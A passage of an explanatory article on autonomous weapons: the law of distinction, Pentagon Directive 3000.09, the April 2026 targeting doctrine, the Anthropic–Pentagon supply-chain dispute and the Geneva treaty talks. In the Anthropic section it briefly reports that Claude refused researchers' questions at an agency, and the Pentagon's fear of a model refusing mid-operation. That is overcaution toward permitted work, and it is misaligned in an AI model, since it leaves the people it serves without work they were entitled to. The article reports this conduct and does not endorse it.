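| Distinction | Is it a missile, or an aircraft that looks like one? | Is he a fighter, and has he surrendered or been wounded? |
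| Proportionality | Where will the shells and wreckage fall? | Who is in the house behind him, and how much does killing him matter? |
| Precautions | Check the settings, limit the arc of fire, hold fire when friendly aircraft return | Look for longer, wait until he leaves the village, stop if he drops what he is carrying |

By choosing when and where to switch the gun on, a crew can answer most of the questions about the missile before it appears, but the answers about the person on foot may change from second to second.

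No treaty expressly requires a human decision for every shot. Those who think the law requires one anyway usually argue that its duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that only people can carry legal duties. The US government accepts that the duties belong to people, but holds that a commander can make the legal judgements when he decides to use a weapon, so the weapon does not have to make them. The dispute is therefore about how much a single human judgement can cover.

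An attack can include many shots, so a commander might judge the whole attack in advance. That is reasonable if he sends a drone to search one square kilometre of open desert for ten minutes. If he sends it to search 100 square kilometres for a day, his one judgement has to cover 100 times the area for 144 times as long, and a road that was empty when he gave the order may be full of refugees by evening. The law doesn't specify how large an area or how long a period is too much for one judgement. As Anews notes, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. For that reason the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues that such weapons make compliance harder.

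On the best reading, existing law allows the ship's gun to fire by itself while the captain monitors it. The law does not specifically ban the village drone, but a commander would find it very hard to use lawfully with present technology, because any doubt about a person's status must be resolved in that person's favour.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

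The directive does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement about how, when and where to use a weapon does not require manual control of it. When the directive was revised in 2023, an official quoted by Breaking Defense said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide weapons through the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits.

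The directive works mainly through testing and permission. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in urgent cases. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that those who authorise or operate the weapon must still use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

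Supervised defences do not need the senior review if they protect a crewed ship, vehicle or base from attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. Phalanx in automatic mode is an example. The 2012 exemption excluded weapons that select people as targets. The 2023 version covers only weapons that select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but it also added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still need testing and have to comply with the law.

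This is close to the line the moral arguments suggest. The ship's gun needs no senior review, while the village drone would need two. But a crewed aircraft is presumably equipment too, so the limit to "materiel" does not protect a pilot or an airliner's passengers if the gun mistakes their aircraft for a missile. Supervision does not guarantee that operators can stop the first wrong shot either, because the directive's definition requires only that they can stop the weapon before it causes "unacceptable levels of damage".

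The directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that separate guidance on the use of force, written by lawyers and tied to treaty obligations, determines whether a person makes a real decision in a given attack.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive. The update must speed the adoption of AI and respect the chain of command, and the secretary must review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. No revised version appears to have become public by December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check. The Pentagon may have missed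 the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine.

Officials do not always closely follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which, unlike the directive, are not binding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published in October. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample was small and included some projects at an early stage, and the answers do not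 show that anyone has broken the directive.

The Pentagon is expanding its use of such weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Some members of Congress want firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. In July, a vote to begin debating the bill in the full Senate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

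### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine tells the American armed forces how to choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg reviewed a copy in June. According to the report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

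A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

The two statements are compatible if the official was describing the present and the doctrine was describing the future. This is the most natural reading, because the doctrine's passage on AI comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. The official's statement is still too broad if it covers every weapon, including Phalanx in automatic mode, although the department may not count that gun's algorithms as AI. The statement also did not say which operational decisions are "critical", so some decisions may fall outside it.

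The doctrine also defines "in the loop" more narrowly than usual, requiring a human to *initiate* the action and not just approve it. When an analyst accepts a target Maven has proposed, the software has taken the first step, so the future the doctrine describes may be closer than its wording suggests. How much would change under "human monitoring" depends on whether the person has to approve an attack or only has a chance to stop it.

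The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. An appendix states that automation is no replacement for human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. Elish would probably find the statement about commanders the most worrying, because it assigns them responsibility without ensuring that they have the time or information to exercise it.

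### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, and by the following winter the two were publicly disputing its terms. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

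The talks failed, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This allowed the Pentagon to bar the company's products from military contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also held, on moral grounds, that humans should make the final decision to use force. In court it argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it also made the broader claim that the ban puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

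The Pentagon argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to refuse lawful work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that many companies in the military's supply chain develop weapons (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The restrictions he described are broader than the two exclusions reported from the talks, so either other terms also applied or Michael overstated the restrictions. The Pentagon also feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

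Horowitz thought Anthropic's position was reasonable but considered the fight unnecessary. He told Schneider that large language models are probably unsuited to controlling autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon was not using them for that or discussing it. He also objected to Anthropic's use of the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", which others had copied.

Anthropic and the Pentagon nevertheless disagreed on principle. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review, so "all lawful purposes" includes them. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not remove by changing its own policy. A supplier is well placed to know how its model fails, which is a reason to let it warn against some uses or decline them. But Anthropic's managers are not elected, and a supplier with different views could refuse to support a legitimate defence.

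The courts have split over the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one was unlawful and violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington court also found that the ban resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its public advocacy.

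The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of the model after delivery. The judges decided only whether the secretary's finding of risk was reasonable and lawful, not whether a machine should make the decision to kill.

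Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

The June memorandum would prevent a similar dispute by removing the supplier's power to limit use. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people read this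 as a response to Anthropic. A commander has good reason to want a system that a company can't switch off during a battle. But the rule also leaves decisions about autonomous weapons almost entirely to the government that uses them, which is one reason many states want a treaty.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be legally binding.

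Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026). The delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

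They agreed on a compromise that gives the group of experts two years to develop "an instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement", although Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the experts must now develop rules rather than only discuss them, but any of the 128 states can still refuse to make the result binding.

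| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Around 100 states, including the seven sponsors | Binding rules, soon |
| United States | Against binding rules |
| Russia | Against binding rules, and objected to the conference's procedures |
| Israel | Against binding rules |
| Ukraine | In favour of a protocol, or willing to accept one |
| China | Has supported a ban, but on a narrow definition |
| ICRC (not a state) | Ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people; restrict the rest |

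Ukraine's position, reported in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), is notable because its own forces use drones that can finish an attack after losing their link. A treaty like the one the ICRC proposes might allow many of these drones, since it would restrict weapons aimed at vehicles but not ban them all. China's position is harder to interpret. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it proposed banning weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that can evolve on their own beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would not cover most real systems.

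The ICRC's proposal would prohibit the drone that hunts people in the village and permit the ship's gun under restrictions. Cases between these two, such as a drone that attacks trucks and kills the drivers, would be harder to decide. The experts will also have to decide what makes a weapon too unpredictable, which requires an agreed way to test for unpredictability.

Supporters of a treaty have a large majority outside the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, although such an instrument need not be binding. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a separate process that no single country can block. Governments agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through such processes outside the convention,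 but the United States, Russia, China and Israel did not join either treaty.
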